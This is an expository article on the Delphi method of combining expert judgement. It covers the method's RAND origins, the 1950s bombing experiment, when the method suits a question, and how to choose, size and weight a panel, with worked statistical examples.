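# The Delphi method: eliciting and combining expert judgement through repeated rounds with controlled feedback

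## What the Delphi method is and where it came from

The Delphi method collects the judgements of several experts and combines them into one group answer without putting the experts in the same room. The person or team running the study, called the convener, sends a questionnaire to a panel of people who know the subject. The convener then summarises the answers, shows the panelists the summary and asks the same questions again, so that each panelist can keep or change an answer after seeing what the others think. Each cycle of answering is called a round. After the last round, the convener takes a summary figure, usually the median, as the group's opinion. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a Californian institute that advised the US Air Force, devised the method around 1950 for questions on which they had neither enough data nor a tested theory. Industrial forecasters and planners adopted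 it in the 1960s, and medical researchers later became its heaviest users.

The original form, the classical Delphi, has four features. Panelists answer anonymously and in repeated rounds. They learn about one another's views only through controlled feedback, a summary that the convener prepares. The result is a statistical group response, a figure that the convener calculates from the individual answers in the last round and that nobody has to endorse. Dalkey (1969), one of the method's inventors, counted three features in *The Delphi Method* because he treated repetition and feedback as one. In *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016), a rocket engineer who joined RAND's forecasting work in the 1960s, treats only anonymity and feedback as indispensable. Under either list, an anonymous survey that goes out once and gives respondents no feedback is not a Delphi.

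### A run from invitation to final median

In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) illustrated the procedure by asking in what year a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150.

The convener has to recruit the panel before sending out any questions. Gordon advises approaching each candidate individually, never with a form letter, and explaining in writing what the project is for, how many rounds it will take and that no names will appear beside statements. In the first round of Helmer's example, each panelist gave a year, and the answers covered more than a century, with the latest being 2100.

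To report such a spread back to the panel, Helmer used the median and the interquartile range. Suppose five panelists estimate how many years some development will take, and answer 4, 7, 10, 15 and 40. The median is the middle answer, 10. The lower quartile is the middle of the lower half (4, 7, 10), which is 7, and the upper quartile is the middle of the upper half (10, 15, 40), which is 15. The interquartile range is the difference between the quartiles, 15 − 7 = 8 years. Roughly the middle half of the answers lie between 7 and 15. Some textbooks leave the median out of both halves, which makes the quartiles 5.5 and 27.5 and the range 22, so with a panel this small the convener needs to state which rule applies. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest answer is. If the fifth panelist said 400 instead of 40, the median would still be 10, while the mean would rise from 15.2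 to 87.2.

In the second round, Helmer's panelists saw the median and the band between the quartiles, and could revise their answers. Anyone whose new answer fell outside the band had to give a reason for placing it so much earlier or later than the majority. For the third round, the convener condensed those reasons, sent them out with a new median and band, and asked for another revision. Panelists whose answers were still outside the band had to explain why the opposing argument had not persuaded them. In the fourth round, all the panelists saw these criticisms and could revise one last time. The final median was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2000.

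The median had moved to a much earlier date than in the first round, and the band had shrunk considerably. Helmer presumed that convincing arguments had caused this. But the rules also made staying outside the band more work than moving into it, and Helmer noticed that panelists without strong convictions moved towards the median once they had to justify themselves.

The choice of the median can be justified without psychology. Dalkey pointed out that, wherever the truth lies, the median is at least as close to it as half of the panel's answers are. In the example of the five panelists, if the development really takes 50 years, the answers 4 and 7 are further off than the median, and only 15 and 40 are nearer. If it takes 12 years, the median is the best of the five answers. Someone who cannot tell which panelist knows most therefore has at least an even chance that the median will be as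 good as or better than the answer of a panelist picked at random. Dalkey called this a very weak statement. It also holds for simple pooling, in which the convener takes the median of one set of independent answers, so later rounds are worth the effort only if they improve on that result.

### The trouble with committees

Groups traditionally pool opinions by talking, and Dalkey named three faults in this approach. The first is the influence of dominant individuals. The group's opinion tends to follow whoever talks most, and how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. The second, which he called "noise", is talk that appears to deal with the problem but serves the interests of individuals or of the group. The third is pressure to conform, and here he cited the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on how far a group can sway one member's judgement.

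Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, had already assigned a remedy to each. Anonymity is meant to limit the influence of a dominant individual. Panelists answer separately and in private, and in the RAND experiment pictured on INFORMS's *Norman C. Dalkey oversees a Delphi Experiment* they sit in separate cubicles. Controlled feedback reduces noise, since the panel sees only what the convener summarises. Gordon adds that the researchers rewrote the reasons behind extreme answers to give them equal weight, however eloquent the people who had offered them. The statistical group response relieves the pressure to conform, because the panel isn't trying to reach unanimity. Opinions normally still differ in the last round, and a dissenter's answer counts in the result even if it never moves toward the majority.

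Helmer complained that people in round-table discussions are unwilling to abandon an opinion they have expressed in public. Repeated rounds help with this because a panelist can change an answer in the second round without the other panelists seeing.

These remedies are partial. Panelists can still see where the majority stands from the median they are sent, and in 1967 Dalkey still listed social pressure among the factors "clearly at work" in a Delphi. The convener also gains some of the influence that the loudest member would have in a committee, by deciding how to word the reasons and which of them to merge. Dalkey limited his case against committees to groups that have to estimate a fact. He asked readers not to apply it to groups that meet to coordinate action, spread responsibility or make policy.

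### From horse races to Project Delphi

RAND began as a project inside the Douglas Aircraft company and became an independent non-profit institute in May 1948, according to *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, an article on the German technology news site heise online. Its staff were soon studying how good expert predictions are, and in 1949 three of them, Abraham Kaplan, Meyer Girshick and A. L. Skogstad, published work on the prediction of social and technological events. Dalkey later reported that, in the early studies, the precision and definiteness of a person's estimates gave some indication of how accurate their short-term predictions would be, and general background knowledge had a small but significant influence. Both effects largely disappeared when the researchers combined individual estimates into group predictions.

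Gordon recalls a little-known in-house project on horse racing. Handicappers, who assess horses' chances, publish forecasts every day, and within 24 hours the race shows who was right. That made them convenient subjects for researchers who wanted to combine several experts' forecasts into one better than any single expert's.

Earlier work had dealt with the statistics of answers that people gave only once. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician who had emigrated from Germany, built on the 1949 study to develop a survey of experts in several stages, which he and Dalkey tried out together. Dalkey called the new element "iteration with controlled feedback" and dated it to 1953, although heise online dates the report on the first experiment to November 1951. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, put the origin in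 the late 1940s to early 1950s. Helmer also worked with the philosopher Nicholas Rescher on the underlying question of how much anyone could know about the future, and they published on it in 1959.

The Delphi method takes its name from "Project DELPHI", the title under which the work began at RAND (Haynes, 1966, *Quantification and Utilization of Subjectively Determined Data*). The name refers to the oracle of ancient Greece, and Gordon says the researchers meant it humorously. Dalkey found it "somewhat misleading" because little about the methods is oracular.

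### The bombing experiment

Dalkey and Helmer described the first experiment in a journal article, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). They gave the method's purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". The group in this experiment had seven members: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability (how well structures stand up to attack), a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

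As heise online puts it, Dalkey and Helmer asked the experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. The bombs in question were of the type dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, with an explosive force of 20 kilotons (20,000 tons of TNT). Haynes describes the subject more soberly, as the capacity of the United States to withstand a nuclear attack.

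The panelists never confronted one another. Each of them answered a series of questionnaires, and by Haynes's account the questions went well beyond the number of bombs. They were meant to bring out four things:

- the reasoning behind the panelist's answer to the main question
- the factors that the panelist thought relevant to it
- the panelist's own estimate of each of those factors
- the data that would help the panelist to judge the factors better, and so to answer with more confidence

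Between rounds, the convener supplied data that panelists had asked for, if it existed. The convener also passed on factors that one panelist had raised and others might have overlooked. For example, if one economist had considered how quickly a bombed industry could recover, the next questionnaire could ask all seven panelists to consider the speed of recovery.

In the early procedure, as Haynes describes it, the convener tried not to pass on anyone's actual opinion, for fear of introducing bias. Panellists therefore could not see how their answers compared with the group's, which is the feature most people now associate with a Delphi. In the run that Helmer described in 1967, by contrast, the panel's median and quartiles went out with every new questionnaire.

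According to heise online, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and after further questionnaires the range narrowed to between 167 and 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to just over twice the lowest.

Haynes writes that the process counted as a success because opinions had converged, but only a nuclear war could have tested the figure. Referring to the same experiment, Dalkey conceded in 1967 that where confirmation is impossible, "all we can say is that opinions do converge". Seven people who receive the same data and the same list of factors will tend to reason along similar lines, whether the data are good or bad, and a factor that none of them thought of could leave every answer wrong in the same direction. Dalkey reported that when researchers later tried the method on questions with known answers, the median moved towards the truth more often than not.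 Haynes warned that opinions could also converge in the wrong direction.

The word "reliable" in the stated purpose does not help here. In 1967 Dalkey used it to describe the range of the estimates, so a panel became more reliable simply by agreeing more closely. In 1969 he used a stricter definition, under which a group's answer is reliable if a second group of equally competent experts would give a similar one. The bombing experiment had only one panel of seven, so it could not show this kind of reliability either. Gordon says that the results of one Delphi panel do not predict those of another.

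Dalkey wrote that one of the most valuable by-products of the exercise was "the skeleton of a model", which others later worked out in great detail. The panelists had presumably supplied much of that skeleton by writing down their factors and their estimates of each. The number itself did little to settle arguments between the armed services. According to heise online, the Navy, which had its aircraft on carriers, rejected the report, and the Air Force, which had the long-range bombers, welcomed it.

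### Into industry, policy and medicine

The report stayed top secret for ten years, so little about the method was public before the 1960s. The 1963 paper was the first peer-reviewed journal article about it, according to *Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method*, a statistical survey of the literature. The method drew wider interest when Gordon and Helmer published their long-range forecast of science and technology in 1964.

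Industry was the first large user of Delphi. In 1969 Dalkey reported a very large increase in applications over three years, most of them by companies that wanted to forecast technological developments. Other organisations were using Delphi to explore policy on education, public transport and public health, though as late as October 1967 Dalkey knew of no case in which anyone had explicitly used it to support a specific policy decision. Khodyakov and colleagues write that researchers in business, education, psychology and the social sciences adopted the method in the 1970s to forecast events and to judge the feasibility and possible effects of proposed policies.

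From the 1980s, medical researchers became the biggest users of the method. In September 2008, Gordon searched a large database of publications for "Delphi study" and found 105 items, far more of them from the health sciences than from any other field. Medical researchers use Delphi panels to assess the quality of care, write clinical guidelines and choose the outcomes that a clinical trial should measure. Some added face-to-face meetings, which the inventors had set out to avoid, and some introduced a formal measure of consensus. They often call the result a "modified Delphi". Conveners also began to recruit people with experience of a problem as well as technical experts.

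As Delphi's users changed, so did what they used it to produce. Forecasts, like the handicappers' predictions for their races, can eventually be checked against what happened. Guideline panels are more often asked what doctors should do, and no single later event will show whether their answer was right.

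## Deciding whether a Delphi suits the question

A Delphi takes weeks and requires busy people to answer the same questions more than once, so a convener needs a reason to prefer it to looking the answer up or asking one specialist. Dalkey looked for one in the kinds of information that reach decision makers. He observed that policy analysts often lack good data or a tested theory for much of what they study. They analyse the part they can and leave the rest to a closing step called "interpretation of results", where they tend to use words like "judgment", "insight" and "wisdom". He complained that nobody explains these words and that there are no standards for telling good judgement from bad.

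### Knowledge, opinion and speculation

Dalkey sorted information by how much evidence supports it. He used "knowledge" for statements that a great deal of evidence confirms, such as the tested laws of natural science and the common-sense fact that unsupported objects fall. He used "speculation" for statements with little or no evidence behind them. Between the two is a broad band of statements that people have some grounds to believe, but too few to call them knowledge. Dalkey found no good name for these and settled on "opinion". He thought "wisdom" and "insight" were flattering names for kinds of opinion.

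The scale also indicates how likely a statement is to be true, with a high probability for knowledge, a middling one for opinion and a low one for speculation. Dalkey admitted that the boundaries are fuzzy and that he had only a rough intuition for where a statement belongs.

He placed Delphi in the middle band, opinion, because analysts had no proper method for handling it. They tended either to dismiss opinion as speculation or to try to turn it into knowledge, which is only sometimes possible. He thought the methods for handling knowledge were in reasonably good order, since scientists can test a claim by experiment and engineers can see whether a device works. He had little advice on speculation except to avoid it. He conceded that most major policy decisions involve more than a little speculation, but found it hard to say how much a decision maker gains when a panel refines it.

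Experts' opinions may also draw on different information, which a panel can combine. If one engineer knows how a new battery behaves in the laboratory and another knows how long a factory takes to build, together they know more about its likely launch date than either does alone. Dalkey called it a tautology that a group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, and equally a tautology that it has at least as much misinformation. The result therefore depends on the procedure for combining opinions, though even a good procedure does not turn opinion into knowledge.

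### Why an expert's judgement might count as evidence

Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, tried to explain why anyone should treat an expert's hunch as evidence, which Dalkey's scale does not explain. Rescher (1997), in *H2O*, a memoir of philosophers he had worked with, describes their paper as the first statement of Delphi's theoretical basis.

The paper departed from the view, argued by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, that explaining an event and predicting it are the same operation. In both, a scientist deduces the event from general laws and the conditions that held beforehand. An astronomer, for example, can deduce an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The deduction is a prediction if made before the eclipse and an explanation if made afterwards. On this view, a person cannot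 make a scientific prediction without laws to deduce it from.

Helmer and Rescher accepted the symmetry between explanation and prediction for the exact sciences but denied it for the inexact ones. In RAND's 1960 edition of their paper, the inexact sciences include engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences. People in these fields often have to work with what Helmer called quasi-laws, generalisations that allow exceptions. According to *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement*, an article on Helmer's thought, he held that forecasters can treat quasi-laws as physicists treat natural laws. He also held that a prediction need not be strictly derived by logic or meet the conditions for a good explanation.

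If a prediction needs no proof, it can rest on evidence that makes it reasonable to believe without guaranteeing it. Much of that evidence may never have been written down. *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* makes the same distinction between evidence and proof, and gives a surprisingly large role in prediction to background information and to personal, local and tacit knowledge (what people know without being able to spell it out). In *Delphi Process*, a short RAND introduction to the method, Brown (1968) credits the expert with a large store of background knowledge and a trained sense of which parts are relevant, so a forecaster would want the expert's conclusion as well as the expert's facts. Brown's reason for asking several experts was that they disagree and that planners are unwilling to rely on one.

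Helmer also made the practical argument that planners who lack an adequate theory can either wait for one or use expert judgement as systematically as possible. Building a mathematical model does not remove the need for judgement, because someone still has to choose the input assumptions, decide where the model applies and interpret the results.

### What has to be true of the expert

An expert's judgement can therefore be evidence, but whether a particular expert's judgement is evidence depends on how closely it follows the truth. Suppose a planner gives a new technology an even chance of arriving within ten years, and an expert then predicts that it will. If such experts predict the arrival of 80% of the technologies that do arrive in time and 30% of those that don't, the chance rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. If they predict arrival equally often whether or not the technology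 arrives, the chance stays at 50%, however long they have worked in the field.

Three such experts who independently answer "yes" raise the chance to 95%. If all three took their view from the same article, they count as one expert and the chance stays at 73%. Similarly, a planner can't count the panelists in a unanimous last round as independent experts, because by then they have seen one another's answers.

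Background knowledge alone does not make people good at prediction. Bach's *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status…* summarises research in which experts do better than novices at meteorology, livestock judging and chess, but generally not at clinical psychiatry, financial advice or long-term political forecasting. Researchers attribute the difference to feedback during training. A weather forecaster soon learns whether it rained, while someone who predicts politics over the next thirty years may not learn the result during their career.

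This is awkward for Helmer and Rescher's argument, because RAND's forecasters wanted Delphi mainly for long-range questions. Dalkey wrote that much long-range forecasting lies in the area of opinion, "and possibly worse". Rescher later noted that forecasters had become disillusioned with the technique. He blamed the wider decline of futurology on a run of disasters, from Vietnam to Chernobyl, that made the likely future unappealing. The lack of feedback on long-range forecasts seems at least as good a reason to be wary. A convener can partly avoid this problem by asking about components that experts could have learned about. For example, someone who has watched twenty factories being built has learned how long construction takes, even if nobody has built a factory for the product in question.

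If nobody on the panel knows anything relevant, the convener will still obtain a median and an interquartile range, and cannot tell from either that the answers were guesses. Pooling answers also cannot remove an error that the panelists share. For example, people tend to underestimate uncertain numbers. *Group Judgment Technology*, the plan for a research project that Dalkey led, reports that using the 63rd percentile (the value that 63% of the answers do not exceed) instead of the median cut the error by about 30%, on a logarithmic scale, over a very large set of answers.

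The same document reports that panels became much more accurate when researchers gave them more hard facts, although each extra fact helped less than the one before. A convener whose panel knows little about the question should therefore look for facts before planning more rounds. If there are none to find, and no candidate can name an experience or a finding that would support an answer, the panel could only speculate. The planner would then do better to look for a course of action that works under several different answers.

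### Questions to settle before recruiting anyone

From these arguments, and from the advice of Khodyakov and colleagues, a convener can put together a series of checks:

1. Can someone look up, measure or calculate the answer? If so, there is no need for a panel. Helmer saw no use for opinions where costs and benefits are clearly measurable. *Group Judgment Technology* also rules out mathematical problems and the design of advanced equipment, because people working on these can check objectively whether they are getting closer to a solution.
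2. Does existing evidence settle the matter? Khodyakov and colleagues advise against a Delphi where the evidence is strong. Incomplete or conflicting evidence is a reason in favour, and many medical panels begin by reading a review of it.
3. Does the answer have to represent a population, or describe how people feel about something that has already happened? That calls for a survey. A Delphi panel is small, and the convener usually picks its members for what they know.
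4. Is there a historical series to extrapolate, and good reason to think the trend will continue? A statistical model is then the place to start.
5. Do some people have relevant knowledge, and is it scattered over several fields? If one person has nearly all of it, an interview will do.
6. Would the experts find it hard to pool their knowledge by talking? They may live too far apart to meet, or junior people may defer to a senior colleague. If they can easily meet and argue as equals, anonymity has less to offer.

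It also matters whether anyone will act on the answer. According to *Group Judgment Technology*, studies that only identified future technologies and estimated their dates had mostly been of marginal interest to decision makers. In the most successful studies, people had defined the policy implications beforehand, as when Corning Glass used a Delphi to select development projects.

Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend the method for exploring agreement and disagreement on complex issues that have no right or wrong answer. Helmer and Rescher's argument gives little support to this use because it treats expert judgement as evidence for a prediction, and judgement cannot be evidence for a right answer where none exists. A study of this kind needs a different justification, such as finding out where the parties to a dispute disagree.

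### Costs and outputs of the alternatives

Khodyakov and colleagues think that researchers use Delphi less often than surveys or interviews partly because it is more demanding for participants. Most studies have two or three rounds, and panelists generally get between one and eight weeks for each. Answering can therefore take from two weeks to nearly six months, not counting the convener's time on summaries. It is not rare for half the panel or more to drop out, so a convener who needs 20 people in the last round might have to recruit 40. Software can shorten the process. Studies on RAND's online platform, ExpertLens, usually take less than four weeks.

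In a prediction market, by contrast, participants trade contracts that pay out, say, one dollar if an event happens. If a contract sells for 30 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at roughly 30%. The organiser needs enough traders and an event that will clearly settle the bets. A market can therefore forecast whether a bridge will open by a certain date, but it can't determine which treatment doctors ought to offer.

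| Method | Main costs | What the user gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Repeated questionnaires, weeks or months of waiting, the convener's work on feedback | A group estimate, its spread, and often reasons that other panelists have considered | Panelists drop out, and the convener influences what they see |
| One-off expert survey | One questionnaire per expert | An estimate and spread from independent answers | Experts cannot point out what others have overlooked |
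| Interviews | Time with each expert, then analysis of the transcripts | Detailed reasoning and unexpected factors | Answers are hard to combine into one figure |
| Statistical model | Data and a skilled analyst | A forecast that others can recalculate | Past patterns may not continue |
| Prediction market | A trading platform, incentives and enough traders | A probability that changes as news arrives | Prices come without reasons, and some questions have no event to settle them |

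The closest alternative to a Delphi is a one-off survey, which lets the convener simply pool the experts' judgements with much less effort. Experiments have given mixed results on whether further rounds make the pooled judgement more accurate. The extra rounds are easiest to justify when the panelists know different things and can learn from one another's reasons.

### Three cases

Suppose a city council wants to know whether it could start charging drivers to enter the centre within three years. A Delphi suits this question because the relevant knowledge exists but no single person has all of it. Khodyakov and colleagues give a similar example of a suitable question, the chance of implementing a policy within three years. The city has never had such a charge, so it has no past data to extrapolate from. But from earlier projects, a lawyer knows how long objections take to resolve, a procurement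 officer knows how late camera contracts tend to run, and a bus manager knows how soon extra buses could be on the road. If the head of transport has already promised a date in public, these experts may hesitate to contradict it in a meeting, but they can do so in an anonymous questionnaire.

Now suppose the charge has been in force for a year and the council wants to know how residents feel about it. A Delphi is unsuitable here because the council wants a description of a population's attitudes, which experts can't make more accurate by reconsidering their answers. The council needs to survey a representative sample of residents. If 1,000 randomly chosen residents reply, the share in favour will have a margin of error of about three percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level. Nobody can calculate such a margin for 20 people whom the convener picked. Feedback could also distort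 the result, because a resident who learned that most of the others approved might give a different answer in the second round, and the council would then be measuring the effect of its own summary.

Brown's main example, a 1960s forecast of the world's population in 2000, is a borderline case for a Delphi. Demographers could project existing birth and death rates forward. There were 36 births and 19 deaths a year per 1,000 people, so the population was growing by 1.7% a year. But they could not tell from these figures how quickly birth control would spread or medicine improve. RAND's panelists expected the birth rate to fall to between 15 and 26 per 1,000, and the death rate to between 10 and 17. At constant rates, the highest birth rate and lowest death rate would give annual growth of 16 per 1,000, or 61% over thirty years. The lowest birth rate and highest death rate would give an annual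 decline of 2 per 1,000, or 6% over thirty years.

Almost all the uncertainty is in the birth and death rates, so the convener should ask the panel about those and leave the projection to a demographic model. Brown suggested that a "resource analyst" could research factual questions, such as the current population, and pass the answers to the panelists. The panel's value depends on who would sit on it. Specialists in contraception, medicine or farming might know of changes that had not yet affected the birth and death figures. If the only available panelists were demographers extending the same figures, the panel would add little to the model and cost more.

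## Choosing and keeping the panel

Whether a panel adds anything to a model, as in the population forecast, depends on its members. The convener chooses them before the first round, and later rounds cannot supply knowledge that none of them has.

### Who counts as an expert

Brown thought selecting experts was complicated even when the convener knows what kind of expertise the study needs. Brown suggested considering people's standing among peers, years of professional experience, access to relevant information and opinion of their own competence. Half a century later, there were still no standard criteria. Shang (2023), in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, found that researchers defined experts by their education, years of practice, publications or membership of a professional association, and sometimes simply recruited people they knew.

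How the convener defines an expert affects who joins the panel. A convener who looks for published work will find researchers, and can read their work before inviting them, but will miss people who never write, such as the procurement officer in the city's road-charging example. Selecting by years of work includes the procurement officer, but also people who have made forecasts for thirty years without learning whether they were right. Peers can suggest good people who neither publish nor hold senior posts, though they are likely to nominate colleagues who trained in the same places and read the same reports.

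Conveners who count lived experience as expertise can recruit patients, carers or residents. Someone who has lived with a disease for years may know better than a doctor which side effects make a treatment unbearable, but this knowledge does not help them judge whether the treatment prolongs life. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, clinical panels commonly include specialists and primary care doctors but no patient representatives, whereas panels on public health often include patients.

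A strict definition of an expert can leave very few candidates. For *Stability of response characteristics of a Delphi panel*, Akins, Tolson and Cole (2005) wanted people who knew about both patient safety and the Baldrige criteria, an American framework for judging how well an organisation is run. Only about 100 people in the United States qualified, and 23 of them joined. If the definition is loose, readers may doubt that the result is expert opinion.

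Formal credentials are a weak guide to choosing panellists. In 1968 Dalkey and his team asked students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate almanac figures such as the number of telephones in Africa. The researchers expected hard science students to do better than humanities students, but the humanities students did better. The students were not experts in what they were estimating, so their results are weak evidence about people who know a subject well. Still, the results are a reason to ask candidates what they know about the question itself, as well as what they have studied.

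### Specialists, generalists and mixed panels

In 1949, Helmer argued that "extreme specialists" may not make the best panelists. Khodyakov and colleagues report that he preferred people with broad expertise who could consider the bigger picture. In the example of the city that wants to charge drivers, a lawyer may estimate well how long objections will take but have little idea when the charge will start, because that also depends on cameras and buses. By 1967 Helmer had another remedy, simulated conflicts. In a passage that the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* quotes, he wrote that they compel a player, "no matter how narrow his specialty", to consider things that would normally influence him less.

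A convener can still include specialists. The lawyer can answer the question about objections, and people with a wider view can estimate the starting date after seeing the lawyer's answer. Brown describes a similar study by the American company TRW, which asked 27 technologists from all its working groups to list technical events likely to occur within 20 years. TRW then sent each of them the combined list to edit freely within their own field. The study ended with about 400 events and their predicted dates.

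Dalkey went further and argued for including people who know less. Even the best-informed member of a group seldom has all the relevant information, so the group could in principle do better than that member by adding what the others know. In his experiments, the less accurate students were also more likely to improve after feedback. He kept his argument conditional because he could not tell how much of the weaker members' information reached the group's answer.

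Shang reports that the current advice is to mix people with different kinds of expertise, although this means more work for the convener and makes agreement harder to reach. Khodyakov and colleagues cite studies that seem to suggest laypeople on mixed panels are more likely to be persuaded by experts, while experts change their answers more on expert-only panels. A convener who wants to know what patients think before doctors have influenced them should therefore give the patients their own panel. If the aim is to find out whether patients and doctors can agree, one panel with equal numbers of each makes more sense.

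### How many panelists

A simple formula shows what a larger panel can and can't do. Suppose that *n* experts each estimate a quantity and the convener averages their answers. Let *b* be the bias they all share, such as a habit of underestimating. Let *s* be the standard deviation of their individual errors around that bias, and *r* the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The expected squared error of the average is

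b² + s² [1/n + (1 − 1/n) r]

The part in brackets comes from adding up the errors. The variance of their sum contains *n* individual variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², and averaging divides the total by *n*². The table gives the result for *b* = 0 and *s* = 1, with two values of *r*.

| Number of experts | Squared error, r = 0.3 | Squared error, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
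| 5 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| No limit | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With *r* = 0.3, adding four experts to the first cuts the squared error by more than half, but adding another 25 cuts it by only 0.12 more. No number of experts brings it below 0.30. Five experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 do better than that, so a convener with five similar panelists may gain more by replacing some of them with people from other backgrounds than by adding 25 of the same kind. This can be true even if the newcomers are less accurate. If the individual variance of the varied group were 50% larger (*s*² = 1.5), the squared error for five would be 0.42, still slightly below the similar group's 0.44. A shared bias is worse, because adding experts or varying their backgrounds does not reduce it as long as everyone has it. If *b* is 0.5, every figure in the table rises by 0.25.

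The formula applies to the mean of answers given before any feedback, and a median behaves somewhat differently. The convener will rarely know *r*, but can ask whether candidates trained together, work for the same employer or rely on the same data. The same concern applies to language models used as panelists, since copies of one model are likely to share many of their errors.

Dalkey drew groups of various sizes at random from the students' answers and found that the average error of the group median was still falling at 29 members, his largest group. This is compatible with the formula, in which the error keeps falling, but ever more slowly, as the panel grows. With *r* = 0.3, going from 20 experts to 29 lowers it from 0.335 to 0.324. Dalkey called the gains in his data quite large. They were probably large because the students were guessing, and their answers to a single question often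 differed by a factor of 10,000, which left a great deal of individual error to average out. Specialists who read the same journals will probably differ less and share more of their errors, so I would not expect his curve to apply to them. Even among the students, the errors were larger than chance differences between group members could explain, and Dalkey attributed the excess to bias.

A convener may also care whether a second panel of the same kind would give the same answer. Dalkey found that two groups' answers agreed more closely when the groups were larger, but he had drawn the groups at random, and he remarked that small advisory groups are probably never chosen that way in practice.

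Akins and colleagues are often cited for the claim that 23 panelists are enough. They used a computer to draw 1,000 and then 2,000 new samples from the first-round ratings of their 23 experts, and found the results stable. Stable results were almost certain because the samples could only repeat ratings these 23 people had already given, so they could not show what other eligible experts would have said. Shang, who recommends between 8 and 23 panelists, relies on this work while conceding that it is a single dated study.

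Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, used first-round ratings from three health research surveys with 175, 333 and 553 usable participants. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and counted how many items had the same median rating as in the full group. On average, samples of 20 reproduced 68% of the medians, samples of 40 reproduced 76% and samples of 60 reproduced 81%. In one survey, only samples of 80 or more passed 80%. Doubling the sample from 80 to 160 added only about three percentage points. For panels drawn from a single group, such as patients or clinicians, they suggest that 20 to 30 people may be sufficient, although samples of that size reproduced only 64% to 77% of the medians.

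These percentages measure agreement with a larger group, which may be wrong. They matter most for studies that rate priorities or guideline items on behalf of several groups, where 60 to 80 participants seems a reasonable target. For a numerical estimate, ten or twenty people who know different things may well be enough. The format also limits panel size. According to Khodyakov and colleagues, panels that meet in person have 9 to 18 members, online panels with discussion typically have 40 to 60, and online panels without discussion can have hundreds.

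### Should the more confident count for more?

In Brown's procedure, panelists rated their own competence on every question, from 1 for the questions they knew most about to 4 for those they knew least about. In an early experiment, Brown and Helmer (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, used such ratings to calculate the group's estimate.

Dalkey found that the students who rated themselves highest were not more accurate, as a subgroup, than the whole group in any of his trials. The correlation between self-rating and accuracy varied from 0.07 in one group to 0.65 in another, so a convener could not have known in advance whether the ratings would indicate accuracy. RAND researchers later reported better results from subgroups selected this way, so the question is more open than Dalkey's 1968 results suggest.

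The group's average self-rating was much more useful. When two separate groups rated their confidence on the same 20 questions, they largely agreed on which questions they felt sure about (mean correlation 0.81). The group answers were also more accurate on those questions. Among questions with a moderate spread of answers, the group median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4 when the average self-rating was 3 or more out of 5, and by about 1.9 when it was between 2.5 and 3. This pattern did not hold for the most widely scattered answers, though Dalkey had few such cases. A plausible explanation is that people who rate themselves too high offset those who rate themselves too low, so the average reflects how much the group knows about the question.

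The evidence on weighting is less encouraging. Khodyakov and colleagues cite a forecasting study by Dietz (1987) in which weighting answers by confidence gave less accurate results than counting them equally. They advise against weights unless evidence shows that the same weights have worked on similar tasks. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, weighting by it makes individual errors average out less well. When one member of a panel of five counts three times as much as each of the others, errors average out only about as well as in an equally weighted panel of four. In the earlier example, with answers of 4, 7, 10, 15 and 40 years, giving the last panelist triple weight would move the median from 10 to 15.

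A convener can still collect the ratings, weight every answer equally and report the average rating beside each result. If the average is low on an important question, the panel may need another expert, and the convener can see this before the second round begins.

### Invitations and conflicts of interest

Khodyakov and colleagues recommend recruiting in several ways at once. The convener can write to people found through the literature, ask them to nominate others, and approach professional societies or advertise on social media. The convener needs to check those who respond to an open call, using a CV or a short description of their experience. If too many suitable people come forward, the convener can choose among them at random. Given the formula, relying on nominations alone is risky because a chain of colleagues may share the same errors.

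Many people invited to join a panel do not take part. For one of the surveys that Manyara and colleagues used, the organisers invited about 1,500 people. Of these, 584 responded and 384 eligible participants completed the first round. That is 66% of those who responded but only 26% of those invited, so a response rate is hard to interpret unless the convener states which group it is a percentage of.

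Some of the best-informed candidates have something to gain from the result. An employee of a camera supplier may know better than anyone how long installation takes, but would also profit if the council believed it could be done quickly. Members of an anonymous panel can't see who has an interest and allow for it, as a committee could, so the convener has to. The convener can ask every candidate to declare financial and professional interests, keep the employee off questions that affect the supplier's sales, or recalculate the result without the employee's answers to see whether it changes. Clinical panels often balance doctors who perform a procedure with doctors from related specialties who don't.

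Khodyakov and colleagues also want conveners to report how they handled conflicts of interest, name the funder and explain the funder's role. They think it is generally better for the research team to stay off the panel. A convener who also answered the questions would be summarising their own answers for the other panellists.

### How many leave, and who

Published dropout rates vary too widely for an overall average to be of much use. Shang gives a range of 0% to 92% for classical Delphis. Manyara and colleagues report that 11% to 33% of participants did not complete all the rounds in recent surveys that developed reporting guidelines. In *Beyond the canvas*, a 2026 study of how to recognise artistic talent, 120 panelists answered the first round, 111 the second and 107 the third, a loss of about 11%. *Developing a Core Outcome Set and a Core Outcome Measurement Set*, a protocol for a study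 on physical restraint in intensive care, treats dropout of up to 20% as generally acceptable but notes that there is no strict threshold.

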